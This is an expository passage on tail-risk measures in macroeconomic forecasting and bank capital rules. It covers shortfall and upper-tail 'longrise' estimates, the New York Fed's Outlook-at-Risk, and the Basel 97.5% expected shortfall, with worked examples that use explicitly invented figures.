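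The shortfall for that forecast depends on the assumed tail. If the 10% quantile were 1.2% (an invented figure), the normal rule would give a 5% shortfall of −0.3%, and a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom would give −1.7% (own calculations). The first would mean a stagnating world economy and the second a severe global recession.

The New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk* covers US growth, unemployment and inflation, and its economists update it on the third Wednesday of each month. They run quantile regressions on the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters and a European Central Bank index of financial stress, then fit a smooth curve to the results. They publish the quantiles from 10% to 90% but not shortfall or longrise, although both could be calculated from the fitted curve. *Look Out for Outlook-at-Risk* (2023), on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, put the 10% quantile of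 growth over the next four quarters at −2.2%. Pesenti (2026), in *U.S. Economic Conditions*, gave a more recent, qualitative assessment, telling a council of community banks in March that the conflict in the Middle East tilted the risks to activity downwards and the risks to inflation upwards.

Shortfall and longrise do appear in European research. *A time-varying skewness model for Growth-at-Risk* (Iseringhausen, 2021) forecasts both for 11 advanced economies. It is a working paper from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, not a regular monitor. In its model, financial conditions can directly change the skewness of the forecast. On average, the model forecasts the lower tail better than quantile regression and a GARCH model do, mainly up to two quarters ahead, and the upper tail better at all horizons up to four quarters.

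In *Macroeconomic-at-Risk*, Lajaunie, Flament and Hurlin (2023) provide a package that computes shortfalls by fitting a normal or skewed t curve to a few quantiles and averaging the curve's tail. They note that international institutions use the approach extensively to forecast quantiles (value-at-risk). Reporting only quantiles inside the estimated grid is defensible, since growth samples contain so little information about what lies beyond it.

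### When the upper tail is the dangerous one

High unemployment is the bad outcome, so the longrise measures the danger and the shortfall describes an unusually strong labour market. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks*, Adams, Adrian and colleagues find that tight financial conditions raise the risk of both high unemployment and low growth.

In February 2023, New York Fed economists writing in Liberty Street Economics estimated a 36% chance that unemployment would be above 5% four quarters later. Like a quantile, this probability leaves open how far above 5% the rate might go. A longrise would answer that, and it can be estimated from the published levels. Suppose the 75 and 90% quantiles were 5.5% and 6.5% (invented figures). A normal upper tail through them gives a 10% longrise of

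$$6.5 + 0.78 \times (6.5 - 5.5) \approx 7.3\%.$$

A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has a multiplier of 1.46 instead of 0.78, and gives 8.0% (own calculations).

Households lose purchasing power when inflation is too high, and central banks also try to avoid inflation that is too low. A monitor would therefore need the longrise for the upper tail and the shortfall for the lower tail. In the same month, the economists put the chance of average inflation above 2.5% over the next four quarters at 37%, and the chance of inflation below 1.5% at 32%. The upper tail was more urgent in 2021 and 2022. The 90% quantile of the inflation forecast began to climb about six months before the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, and levelled off once the increases began.

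### The 97.5% shortfall in bank capital rules

Under the Basel Committee's market-risk standard, a bank that uses its own models computes the 97.5% expected shortfall of its trading portfolio every day, over a ten-day horizon.

The standard does not prescribe a model. A common choice is historical simulation, in which the bank applies past ten-day market moves to its current portfolio. With 250 such moves, the worst 2.5% is 6.25 outcomes, so the shortfall is the sum of the six largest losses and a quarter of the seventh, divided by 6.25. This method needs no quantile grid, but it cannot simulate a market move worse than the worst one in the sample.

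Two adjustments follow. The bank scales the result to a 12-month period of severe stress for its portfolio, so that a calm recent year does not make the capital requirement too low. It also adds an amount for positions that would take longer than ten days to sell or hedge. If the ten-day shortfall is 100 for the whole portfolio and 60 for the part that takes 20 days, the adjusted figure is

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 60^2} \approx 117.$$

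A portfolio's shortfall can be split in the same way as GDP's. Dimitriadis and Hoga forecast how much each of five large stocks contributes to the portfolio's 97.5% shortfall, and choose the holdings so that every stock contributes the same amount. In their test, this portfolio had a higher average return and lower downside risk than one with equal holdings.
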